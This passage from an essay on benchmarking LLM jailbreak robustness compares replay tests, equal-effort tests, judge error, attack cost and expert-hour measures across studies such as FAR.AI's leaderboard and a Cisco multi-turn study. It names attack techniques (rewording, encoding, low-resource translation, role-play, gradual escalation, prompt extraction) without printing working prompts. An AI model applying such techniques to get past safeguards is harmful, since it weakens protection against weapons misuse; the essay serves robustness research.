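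Newer models generally resisted the attacks better than older ones, most clearly within the same model family. Some methods also did much worse than their inventors had reported. These methods typically reword a harmful question or split it into parts, which can change its meaning. The model then answers a different question, and a lenient judge would count that answer as a jailbreak.

Attacks succeeded less often on some small models than on large ones because the small models couldn't follow the attacks' complicated instructions. This protection has little to do with safeguards, and a simpler request might still jailbreak the same models.

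The trend towards lower success rates in newer models has more than one possible explanation. Huang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B or GPT-4o-mini to build any attack that required a model, to save money and treat the methods alike. Both models are old, so the newest models were tested with attacks adjusted to their predecessors. OpenAI and Meta also had time to train newer models against the published methods. Better general safeguards probably explain some of the improvement, but the test can't show how much.

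### Attacks found on one model and patched on another

An example with invented figures shows how much bias a replay test can leave. Models A and B are equally robust, but A is more popular, so hunters have found 100 jailbreaks on A and only 20 on B. Suppose 60% of the jailbreaks found on each model also work on the other. A tester runs all 120 on both models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
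| Jailbreaks that hunters found on this model | 100 | 20 |
| Jailbreaks in the pool that work on it | 112 | 80 |
| Jailbreaks that work after A's developer patches 90 of the 100 found on A | 22 | 80 |

The published lists make A look five times as weak as B. The replay test reduces the ratio to 1.4, which is much closer but still wrong. Once A's developer patches most of the known jailbreaks, the bias reverses and A looks much stronger than B. A may have become somewhat harder to break, but the replay test would exaggerate the improvement if the patches covered only the published wording, or if A still had hundreds of undiscovered weaknesses.

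A tester who knows which model each jailbreak was first found on can make a better comparison by measuring how often each model's jailbreaks work on the other. Before the patches, 60 of A's 100 jailbreaks work on B, and 12 of B's 20 work on A. Both shares are 60%, which correctly suggests that the models are equally robust. The tester could also use only jailbreaks that people found on a third model. Neither method would fix the problem of patching, and both require catalogues to record the model on which people first found each attack.

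In 2024, Chao and colleagues reported testing the most popular template from a website called Jailbreak Chat on four models. It worked on 90% of harmful requests to Vicuna but on none to Llama-2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They thought OpenAI had probably patched its models against the template because it was so popular.

Judged by that one template, three of the four models would have seemed perfectly safe. But Chao and colleagues also tried an attack that searches for wording suited to each model, and it succeeded on 93% of requests to GPT-3.5, 90% to Llama-2 and 78% to GPT-4. The template's zero success rates were therefore almost no guide to what a determined attacker could do.

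Patching is a guess based on the scores, and it doesn't explain very well why Llama-2, an open-weight model, scored zero. Meta might have trained Llama-2 to resist the template before release. Llama-2 was also very cautious, refusing more than 60% of a set of harmless requests on similar topics.

### An experiment with 150 similar models

Attacks can also fail to carry over between models for reasons unrelated to patches or better training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training the same model twice produces the same vulnerabilities.

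Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Both stages involve random choices, which the developer controls with a number called a seed. In this experiment, the pretraining seed set the model's initial values and the order of the documents, while the post-training seed set only the order of the training examples.

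Chang and colleagues started with 25 data recipes, or ways of choosing and filtering the documents. Each recipe had three publicly available models from separate pretraining runs. The researchers used the same safety training to make two versions of each of these 75 models, with different post-training seeds, for a total of 150. Each had about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so they were tiny compared with commercial chatbots.

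They then sent every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts and collected 20 answers to each, about 9.6 million in total. For each prompt, they calculated how often each model failed to refuse. They measured how closely these rates matched between pairs of models, using a correlation that would be 1 if two models had the same pattern of vulnerabilities. They adjusted it for the random noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

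| What the two models had in common | Correlation | Prompts that reliably broke one and also reliably broke the other | Pairs with the same best template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different post-training seed | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| Same data recipe, different pretraining run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Different data recipe and pretraining run | 0.779 | 58.7% | – |

A prompt "reliably" broke a model if the model failed to refuse it at least nine times out of ten. The last column uses 91 jailbreak templates, each combined with several harmful requests. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs when only the post-training seed changed, but in 27% when the pretraining seed changed.

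For all 25 recipes, repeating pretraining on the same data therefore changed which jailbreaks worked almost as much as switching to different data did. Even the 0.811 figure probably overstates how similar the models are in detail, because almost any two models will refuse the plainest requests and comply with the strongest templates.

Even when one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed in 25.3% of comparisons with a model from another run of the same recipe. When only the post-training seed changed, it reversed in 2.2%. The pattern of vulnerabilities was so distinctive that 50 randomly chosen prompts were enough to identify the right pretraining run among all 75 about 98% of the time.

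Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run with its original seed on their own computers. The resulting models correlated with the original and each other at 0.844 on average, much closer to the figure for separate runs than to 0.984. Small numerical differences between computers, or between two runs on the same computers, were apparently enough to change the result of training. Some of a model's vulnerabilities therefore seem to be accidents that neither the developer nor the data determined.

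### How far to trust the experiment

The result held for two smaller model sizes and when the researchers replaced the safety data in post-training with other public data. The automated judge was a more serious problem because it often missed refusals. It put the average success rate at about 53%, but correcting it with human labels lowered the rate to about 28%. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written each one. Models from the same pretraining run still matched each other better, by about 0.16, with a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.29.

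The 27% figure is noisier than the correlations, because the researchers measured each template on only 5 to 24 prompts. Noise can't fully explain the low figure, since models that shared a pretraining run agreed much more often despite the same noise. A bigger uncertainty is whether the findings apply to commercial models, which are far larger and often have separate classifiers. No one has published a similar experiment at that scale, probably because it would require pretraining several large models just to compare them.

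The experiment also analyzed the overall jailbreak success rate separately from which jailbreaks work. The choice of data mattered much more for the overall rate, explaining an estimated 49% of its variation between models, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the post-training seed, though all three estimates had wide ranges. A model's overall jailbreak success rate is therefore a better guide to its training data than a list of the prompts that break it.

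Even the overall rate depends partly on chance in the training run. When Chang and colleagues compared two training recipes using one model from each, they got the order wrong in 23.4% of cases, judged against the average of all six models from each recipe. This matters more for claims that one company's training methods are safer than another's than for a choice between two finished products, because the customer gets the particular model that the training run produced.

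### What this means for a catalogue built on one model

If someone collected 100 prompts that reliably broke one model, Chang and colleagues' figures suggest that about 75 would reliably break a copy that differed only in its post-training seed, and about 61 would reliably break a copy from a new pretraining run. The newly pretrained copy would appear to have about a fifth fewer vulnerabilities than the other copy, even though the developer had trained it in the same way. This is an extrapolation, because Chang and colleagues did not test jailbreaks that people had collected by attacking one model.

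A less strict measure gives a smaller bias. The researchers took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and calculated how often they worked on another. The rate was about 7% lower for a model from a different run of the same recipe and 8% lower for a model trained on different data. Attacks therefore carried over well on average, even though the best template usually changed.

If large models behave similarly, this effect is much too small to explain the fall from 91 working jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 to 11 on Fable 5. It could explain part of the fall from 130 to 91, but only if Opus 4.8 came from a new pretraining run and hunters had found many of the 130 by attacking Opus 4.7 itself. Models from different companies also differ in design, safety training and filters, so jailbreaks may transfer less well between them than in this experiment. A catalogue of mostly ChatGPT jailbreaks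 would then probably make unfamiliar models look safer than they are, unless OpenAI had already patched most of the entries.

The bias is worst when a tester replays only one or two famous attacks. An attack usually becomes famous because it worked exceptionally well on some model, and the experiment suggests that a different attack would often work best on another model.

### One version of an attack out of many

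Most attacks have settings, such as which template to use or how many examples to include, and a catalogue may contain only one version of each. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* measured how much this misses for two attacks on three small open-weight models. Together, the tested versions of an attack succeeded on 18 to 33 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the best single version did. Some of that gain comes from having more tries, but different versions also tended to work on different requests.

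One of the attacks teaches the model a code, then sends the request in that code. The researchers tried 36 versions of this attack on each of the three models, using the same 100 requests. The table shows what a tester would have concluded from each of three ways of choosing a version.

| Model | Version that worked best on Mistral-7B | Version that worked best on the model itself | At least one of the 36 versions |
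|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 37% | 52% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 17% | 43% |

Replaying only the version that worked best on Mistral-7B would make Llama-3.1-8B look almost immune, even though other versions together broke it on 43% of the requests. The replay test would still rank the three models correctly, because their order is the same in every column. But it would make Mistral look 81 times as vulnerable as Llama, when the ratio was about five with each model's own best version and a little over two with all 36 versions.

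### When two success rates are comparable

Even with a perfect collection of attacks, a tester has to turn the models' answers into success rates. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that comparing these rates makes sense if they both estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and measure those quantities accurately.

They illustrate the first condition with a medical example. It would be misleading to compare the two-year survival rate on a new treatment with the three-year survival rate on an old one. Jailbreak papers sometimes make a similar mistake, for instance by giving one attack 392 tries at each request and another only one. A replay test avoids this mistake if every model gets the same number of tries.

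Replay tests can break the first condition in a less obvious way. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which the attacker builds using the target itself, from transfer attacks, which are built using a different model. If hunters develop a catalogue on GPT-5.5 and a tester replays it on both GPT-5.5 and Grok, the success rate on GPT-5.5 measures how well direct attacks work, while the rate on Grok measures how well transfer attacks work, even though the prompts are identical.

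The second condition can fail because of the requests. One well-known study used 160 supposedly harmful requests, and models answered between 31% and 52% of them without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable.

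### A judge that makes different mistakes on different models

The second condition can also fail because of the judge, even if the judge is equally accurate for every model. If a is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

measured rate = (share of successes it recognises) × a + (share of failures it wrongly accepts) × (1 − a).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two models actually succeed half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's answers, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The table shows how this would look with 100 attempts on each model.

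| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 50 | 50 |
| True successes that the judge recognises | 38 | 45 |
| Failures that the judge wrongly accepts | 8 | 15 |
| Measured successes | 46 | 60 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |

The judge misses more successful attacks on A and counts more failed attacks on B as successes. A reader would conclude from the gap of 14 percentage points that B was weaker, though the models are equally robust. Because the error is systematic, running more attempts would only make the tester more confident in the wrong answer.

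A tester can correct the result if people check a sample of answers from each model. The tester subtracts the share of failures that the judge wrongly accepts from the measured rate, then divides by the share of successes it accepts minus the share of failures it accepts. The true rate is (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for B and (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for A. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each model, but they found that few researchers do.

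They also describe a real case in which changing the judge reversed the order of two models. According to a rule-based judge, an attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%. At least one judge must have been badly wrong about at least one model, but the rates alone don't show which judge.

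*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that this problem is widespread. Judges that did well on one model's answers often did worse on another's, and many were close to random guessing on some models under attack. This is a reason for caution about the JailMeter results, because all the answers in its judge's test set came from GPT-4o-mini. The judge agreed with human labels on 97% of that set, and a smaller version used for the 12-model comparison agreed on 95%. The human labellers also followed the JailMeter researchers' own definition of success, which favoured their judge over others.

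### A review of 76 papers

Researchers often don't explain what they mean by a harmful answer. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 66 reported attack success rates. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to whatever judge they used. The review covered papers from major conferences that called their work red teaming, so it may not represent jailbreak research as a whole.

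To see how much the choice of judge matters, Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges from these papers on the same set of answers. The answers came from Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which each received the same 520 harmful requests under two attacks. One researcher also labelled all 1,040 answers to the weaker attack by hand.

| Judge, weaker attack | Success rate on Llama-2 | Success rate on Llama-3 |
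|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The human labels showed little difference in vulnerability between the two models, and six of the eight judges agreed. But the HarmBench classifier made Llama-2 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama-3 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-2. Two papers with different judges could run the same attack on the same models, get the same answers, and reach opposite conclusions about which model was safer.

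Each judge made a particular kind of error. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3, mostly requests for misinformation such as fake news. OpenAI's tool wrongly flagged 34 of Llama-3's answers, 32 of them apparently refusals. Most of these refusals concerned bombs or other weapons, and the tool seems to have flagged them for their wording even though the model had declined to help.

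This is a single disagreement about two old models, and one person provided all the human labels. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the result from OpenAI's tool was statistically significant. The success rates were very low, so a few dozen mistakes were enough to change the order. Judges are most likely to reverse a ranking when the real difference is small. When Wan and colleagues compared the two attacks instead of the two models, all eight judges rated the same attack stronger, by 58 to 91 percentage points.

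*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found a larger disagreement over which attacks work. The researchers tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models. Translating requests into languages with little training data had the highest success rate, 96.0%, when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, and the lowest, 2.7%, when the judge was a language model following the StrongREJECT scoring instructions. Of the 50 Vicuna answers the researchers examined, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

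The order of the models was more stable. The table averages their published results over the eight attacks.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Qwen3 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Trained classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| Language model with StrongREJECT instructions | 10% | 23% | 47% |

All three judges ranked Vicuna as the easiest model to break and Llama 2 as the hardest, even though two of them ranked translation as the best attack and the third ranked it as the worst. Averaging over eight attacks probably helped them agree on the models, because a judge's mistakes on one attack had less effect on the average. They still differed on the size of the gap. Vicuna looked about twice as vulnerable as Llama 2 according to the judge that searched for refusal phrases, and nearly five times as vulnerable according to the one with the StrongREJECT instructions.

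## Giving every model the same effort

In an equal-effort test, the testers search for working jailbreaks on every model with the same methods and budget, rather than running the same old attacks on each model as in a replay test. This is the most direct correction for attention bias, because the testers decide how much attention each model gets. They still have to choose the methods, and whether to measure the budget in attempts, money, hours or computation. Those choices can change how far apart the models look, and sometimes which one looks weaker.

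### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose each attempt to break a model succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − q)^K.

(K counts attempts here, whereas in the discovery formula it counted weaknesses.)

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety test results, gives realistic values for q. It lists the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. In November 2026, Gray Swan reported a chance of 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The other rows of the table apply the formula to those two figures.

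| Attempts | Gemini 4 Neon | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 44% | 13% |
| 50 | 95% | 51% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 76% |

With one attempt each, Gemini looks four times as easy to break as Astra. With 100 attempts each, it looks only 1.3 times as easy, although neither model has changed. If attackers made 100 attempts on Astra and ten on Gemini, Astra would look easier to break, because they would have a 76% chance of breaking it and a 44% chance of breaking Gemini.

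Real attempts aren't independent. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every request has a 5% chance of getting through, or that a tenth of the requests get through half the time and the rest never do. After 100 attempts at each request, an attacker would have answers to 99% of the requests in the first case and only 10% in the second. The formula exaggerates the value of persistence when some requests are much better protected than others, but understates it when attackers learn from their failures, because q then rises. Developers can also limit an attacker's attempts by suspending accounts that keep sending suspicious requests.

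### FAR.AI's test of four flagship models

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard is a large equal-effort test. Timm and colleagues attacked the newest flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, after a first round that included three older models. They covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each domain had 72 harmful requests. Half of these asked for technical details with little legitimate use, and the other half openly stated a harmful aim.

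A program built 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random, and one experienced tester designed another 500. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers filtered the attacks in stages. An attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24. The researchers ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

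| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,000 | Over $14,000 |

The filtering probably lost few universal jailbreaks. An attack that works on exactly 75% of requests would pass the first stage about 97% of the time. The automated judge, which missed almost a quarter of real successes, probably lost many more.

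The gap between Grok and Gemini is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% interval is about 50 to 80 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 random attacks for Grok and about 11 to 28 for Gemini.

The gap depends on who is attacking. Among random attacks, 6.3% were universal jailbreaks of Grok and 1.8% of Gemini, a ratio of 3.5. Among the expert's attacks, 77% were universal jailbreaks of Grok and 46% of Gemini, a ratio of 1.7. Gemini's safeguards therefore made a bigger relative difference against an unskilled attacker than against a skilled one. Someone picking attacks at random from the expert's list would usually break either model within two or three tries.

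The expert did not tailor the attacks to any particular model, so a determined attacker could probably do better. Even so, both searches found the same weak safeguards. An automated search with no expertise was enough to identify them, but not to show how weak they would be against an expert.

Timm and colleagues used the highest reasoning level for Grok and Gemini, but a medium level for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the first stage. The highest level generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference favoured Grok and Gemini and can't explain why they did worse.

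### What a universal jailbreak costs

The simplest way to estimate the cost of a universal jailbreak is to divide what the testers spent by the number they found. Multiplying that cost by the number found gives the total spent on random search, which was about $3,650 for Grok ($58 × 63) and about $5,000 for Gemini ($278 × 18). The search cost about 37% more on Gemini, which is why each universal jailbreak cost 4.8 times as much there, even though the search found only 3.5 times as many on Grok.

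Money is a sensible measure of effort for attackers who have to pay for access, but it makes expensive models look more robust. Suppose Model A breaks after 100 attempts at 50 cents each, and Model B after 200 attempts at 10 cents each. A costs $50 to break and B costs $20, even though B withstood twice as many attempts. If A's developer cut its price by 80%, A would become cheaper to break than B with the same safeguards as before.

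An attacker also needs only one jailbreak and would stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore modelled someone who tries each attack on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the survivors on 103. They chose 103 because it is enough to distinguish an attack that works on 85% of requests from one that works on 75%, with small chances of error. The modelled cost is

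price per attempt × attempts per attack × attacks tested per success × redundancy factor.

For example, suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, a tenth of attacks pass the first test, and one attack in 50 is universal (all invented figures). The first test takes eight attempts, and each attack that passes takes another 95, so the average is 17.5 attempts, or $1.75, per attack. Testing 50 attacks, which would yield one universal attack on average, costs $87.50.

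The redundancy factor raises the cost when the successful attacks resemble one another. If ten equally good jailbreaks each use the same number of techniques, and any two share half of them, the formula counts only 2.5 distinct jailbreaks and multiplies the cost by four. This step is debatable, because someone testing attacks in random order will reach the first of ten working attacks just as quickly whether or not the ten are alike. Similarity matters more for patching, since one fix could block all ten.

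| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

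Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models, so the differences between the models come entirely from the other domains.

The two cost measures give different weakest domains for Grok. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI called cyberattacks Grok's weakest domain, at a cost of $24, which appears to be the simple average. On the modelled measure, the cost for cyberattacks was $206, the highest of the four domains in which Grok broke. The measures may differ because many of the successful cyberattacks were variations on the same few techniques.

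The dollar figures also depend heavily on the attacker's method. An attacker who skipped the first test and ran every attack on 103 requests would pay between $719 and $954 for Grok, depending on the domain, and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini. But when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions in their cost model, Grok was always the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest, so the order of the models is much more trustworthy than the prices.

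### What finding nothing can prove

The $14,200 in the table is a lower bound, because nobody can calculate an average cost per jailbreak from zero jailbreaks. It relies on the statistical rule of three, by which n failures in a row give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the success rate. If a randomly chosen attack works with probability p, the chance that 1,000 attacks in a row fail is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. After 1,000 failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about three attacks in 1,000 work.

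Timm and colleagues calculated the cost as if the search had found about three universal jailbreaks instead of none. An attacker would then have to test about 333 attacks for each success. If each test cost $10 (an invented price), the bound would be about $3,300. FAR.AI's own cost estimates gave a figure of $14,200.

This is a bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend much less. If three attacks in 1,000 worked, someone who tested 100 would have a 26% chance of finding at least one that worked.

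The bound also depends on how hard the testers searched. Ten failed attacks would show only that fewer than about 26% of such attacks work, while 10,000 failures would lower that limit to 0.03%. Even a very robust model can't get a high bound if testers have barely attacked it. FAR.AI reported the same $14,200 bound for every model and domain where it found nothing, so we can't use it to tell whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

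FAR.AI describes the difference in cost between models as more than a hundredfold. That figure compares Grok's simple average of $58 with a lower bound from a more complicated cost model. When the cost model is used for both, the lower bound is 69 to 139 times Grok's cost, depending on the domain. The gap is still very large, and the true one could be larger.

Above all, the bound applies only to attacks like the ones FAR.AI tried. Its searches also found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but the UK AI Security Institute developed one that year in only six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. At an assumed $200 an hour, that expert time would cost $1,200. OpenAI updated the safeguards afterwards, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger version. Even so, a skilled person who adapts to the model can find attacks that a search of a thousand random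 combinations misses.

### What the leaderboard left out

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed prompts tend to stop making progress. The omission therefore probably overstates the robustness of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol more than that of Grok and Gemini. Fixed prompts already break Grok, so an adaptive success would change its result little, but a single success against Fable 5 would show the price of breaking it, for which there is now only a bound.

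Past attention also influenced the test. Most of FAR.AI's techniques came from papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, and only a few came from its own staff. Although testers gave the four models equal effort in July 2026, outsiders had put more effort into some than others in the preceding years. As in a replay test, this could bias the results in either direction. OpenAI has had more opportunity to train its models against techniques that people developed on ChatGPT, but those techniques might work less well on Grok. The results suggest that any such drop in effectiveness was not large enough to protect Grok.

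FAR.AI set out to test whether developers had blocked attacks that anyone could find. Why a model resists such well-known techniques doesn't matter much to a customer or a regulator. It matters more to someone who wants to know how the models would do against a new technique, because years of public attacks on one company's models may have taught that company only about old ones.

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that jailbreaks differ in severity and that the results weren't a full assessment of Gemini's safety. He is right that a count of universal jailbreaks doesn't measure harm. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or would really help a criminal. But an attack had to produce detailed answers to more than three-quarters of the requests in a domain, which is much harder than getting a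 single embarrassing reply. Shah's objection is a good reason not to assume that all 249 jailbreaks could cause serious harm, but it doesn't explain why the same search found none on two rival models.

### How quickly a ranking ages

All four companies have released newer models since July, and the order may have changed. The security company F5 scores models' resistance to attack, and higher is better. F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026) lists 93.08 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in July 2026 and 16.25 for Grok 4.3. Grok's low score fits FAR.AI's finding that it was weak. A later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts Grok 4.7 third with 93.31, just ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5.

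Claude Sonnet 5's score rose five points to 98.00 between the two editions. Either Anthropic changed the model's safeguards or F5 changed its test, so scores from different months aren't strictly comparable. But a five-point change is far too small to explain Grok's rise of 77 points. SpaceXAI has probably improved its safeguards a great deal, at least against the kinds of attack that F5 uses. F5 sells AI security products, so it isn't a disinterested judge, but it has no obvious reason to favour Grok.

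Old jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 and 4.5 will stay in the public record. Someone counting "Grok" entries in December 2026 would mostly be counting failures of models the company has already replaced.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures robustness by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. This measure covers adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI's prices leave out. The institute expects a novice to take far longer.

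Davies (2025) made several such comparisons in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work. The first was the fortyfold difference described earlier.

| Comparison | Harder to break | Easier to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems six months apart, biological misuse | Over 7 hours | 10 minutes |
| Two companies' recent models, biological misuse | About 5 hours | About 30 minutes |
| One model, two kinds of harm | About 5 hours (biological) | About 10 minutes (other) |

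The last row helps explain why the public record can seem contradictory. Developers have put their strongest safeguards around a few kinds of harm, so a developer may truthfully report that testers struggled to get help with biological weapons while people on X post other harmful answers from the same model within minutes of its launch. Davies observed that jailbreaking looks very easy on social media and much harder in companies' papers, and both impressions can be accurate.

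Davies called hours "a pretty rough metric", and luck is one reason. Suppose two systems are equally robust, and an expert has the same small chance of success in every minute of searching. The probability that one search takes at least r times as long as the other is then 2/(1 + r), which is about 5% for a fortyfold gap and 18% for a tenfold gap. If each of the institute's figures comes from a single search, the tenfold difference between companies is fairly weak evidence on its own. The fortyfold difference is more convincing, partly because the institute knows the cause: the earlier system still had a publicly known weakness.

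The measure also changes as the experts improve. Davies said that the institute's attackers had developed more sophisticated methods each time defences got better. Seven hours of expert work in 2025 may therefore reflect more skill than seven hours in 2023, in which case comparing the raw times would understate how much safeguards had improved. The institute can limit this by having the same team attack different models in the same month.

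The institute's attention also affects the models, because its staff report the weaknesses they find and help developers fix them. Compared with a company that never invites them in, one that does so before launch may end up with a more robust model, but also with a published statement that the institute broke it.

In 2025, the institute found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The scores explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort developers put into safeguards. A more capable model can be easier to attack if the system monitoring it isn't capable enough to follow the conversation.

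The newest figures, from 2026, mostly concern cyberattacks. GPT-5.5 took six hours to jailbreak. For GPT-5.6, the security vendor Penligent reports, citing OpenAI's system card, that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected more testing to uncover similar ones. These times are much longer than the ten minutes Davies gave for harms other than biological misuse, which suggests that at least one company has extended its stronger safeguards to cyberattacks. A few hours of skilled work could still defeat those safeguards in the versions tested.

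### Spending the same computation

Hours are a poor measure of effort for automated attacks, because a program can do more in an hour on faster hardware. *Risk Under Pressure* instead compares attacks at equal spending, much of which goes on computation when the attacks are automated.

Two attacks with the same number of attempts can use very different amounts of computation. One of the automated attacks Beyer and colleagues described needs about four times as many model runs as another to attack a single request, but a tester who counts only finished prompts would record one attempt for each.

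A large model needs more computation for each reply, so a fixed computation budget allows fewer attempts against it, just as a fixed sum of money allows fewer attempts against an expensive model. Computation also doesn't measure the work people put into inventing an attack. The expert who spent seven hours on a new method may have sent the model relatively few prompts and spent most of the time thinking. Measuring that attack by computation alone would make the model look very easy to break.

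A careful tester could report the attempts, money, hours and computation needed to break each model. If one model takes more of all four than another, the choice of measure doesn't affect their ranking. If the measures rank the models differently, the right one depends on whether the most worrying attacker is short of money, time or skill.

### One message or a whole conversation

Two tests can each apply equal effort to every model and still rank the models differently. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco study, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five companies. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and also ran 6,986 attacks in conversations, where the attacker could respond to a refusal by rewording the request or working up to it gradually.

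| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and Nova 2 Lite were almost equally vulnerable to single prompts. In conversations, attacks on Grok succeeded 11 times as often as attacks on Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest rate of all 15 models. A buyer who saw only the single-prompt results would have had no reason to prefer either.

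The conversations are probably closer to what a determined attacker would do, but they also requested different things from the single prompts. Many of the single prompts concerned profanity, hate speech or specialised advice, while the conversations covered topics such as murder and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. Amazon's models may be lax about swearing and strict about violence, so some of the reordering could come from the requests rather than the number of messages. Testing the same requests in both formats would separate the two explanations.

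The prompts may also favour some models. Cisco's team deliberately included prompts with high success rates and, as in a replay test, prompts that worked well on some models may work less well on others.

Small differences in the conversation results aren't reliable. Each model faced roughly 470 attacks, but these came from only about 97 conversations. If attacks within a conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the uncertainty could be about twice what it would be if all 470 were independent. Chance could easily explain the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 (11.2%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (13.4%), but not the gap between either of them and Gemini 3 Pro.

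The conversational strategy mattered less than the model. Conley and Chang compared five strategies, such as role-play and gradual escalation. Averaged across models, success rates ranged from 20% for the least effective strategy to 30% for the most effective. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart.

Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut the success rate of attacks in conversations from 88% to 43%. The two versions have almost the same name, and someone writing a forum post about "Grok 4.1" might not mention which one they used. Testers who want to give models equal effort therefore also need to report the settings, and ideally to test the settings most customers use.

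Cisco's results partly support FAR.AI's. Cisco tested older Grok and Gemini models than FAR.AI did, but conversational attacks still succeeded most often against models from those two companies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did much better, though some attacks succeeded against every one of them. GPT-5.4 resisted nearly all single prompts but failed in about a quarter of the conversational attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could have similar weaknesses, which FAR.AI's fixed prompts would not have revealed.

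### Thousands of hours for one universal jailbreak

Attackers can spend a lot of effort on a model and add very few vulnerabilities to the public record. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model protected by its Constitutional Classifiers. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

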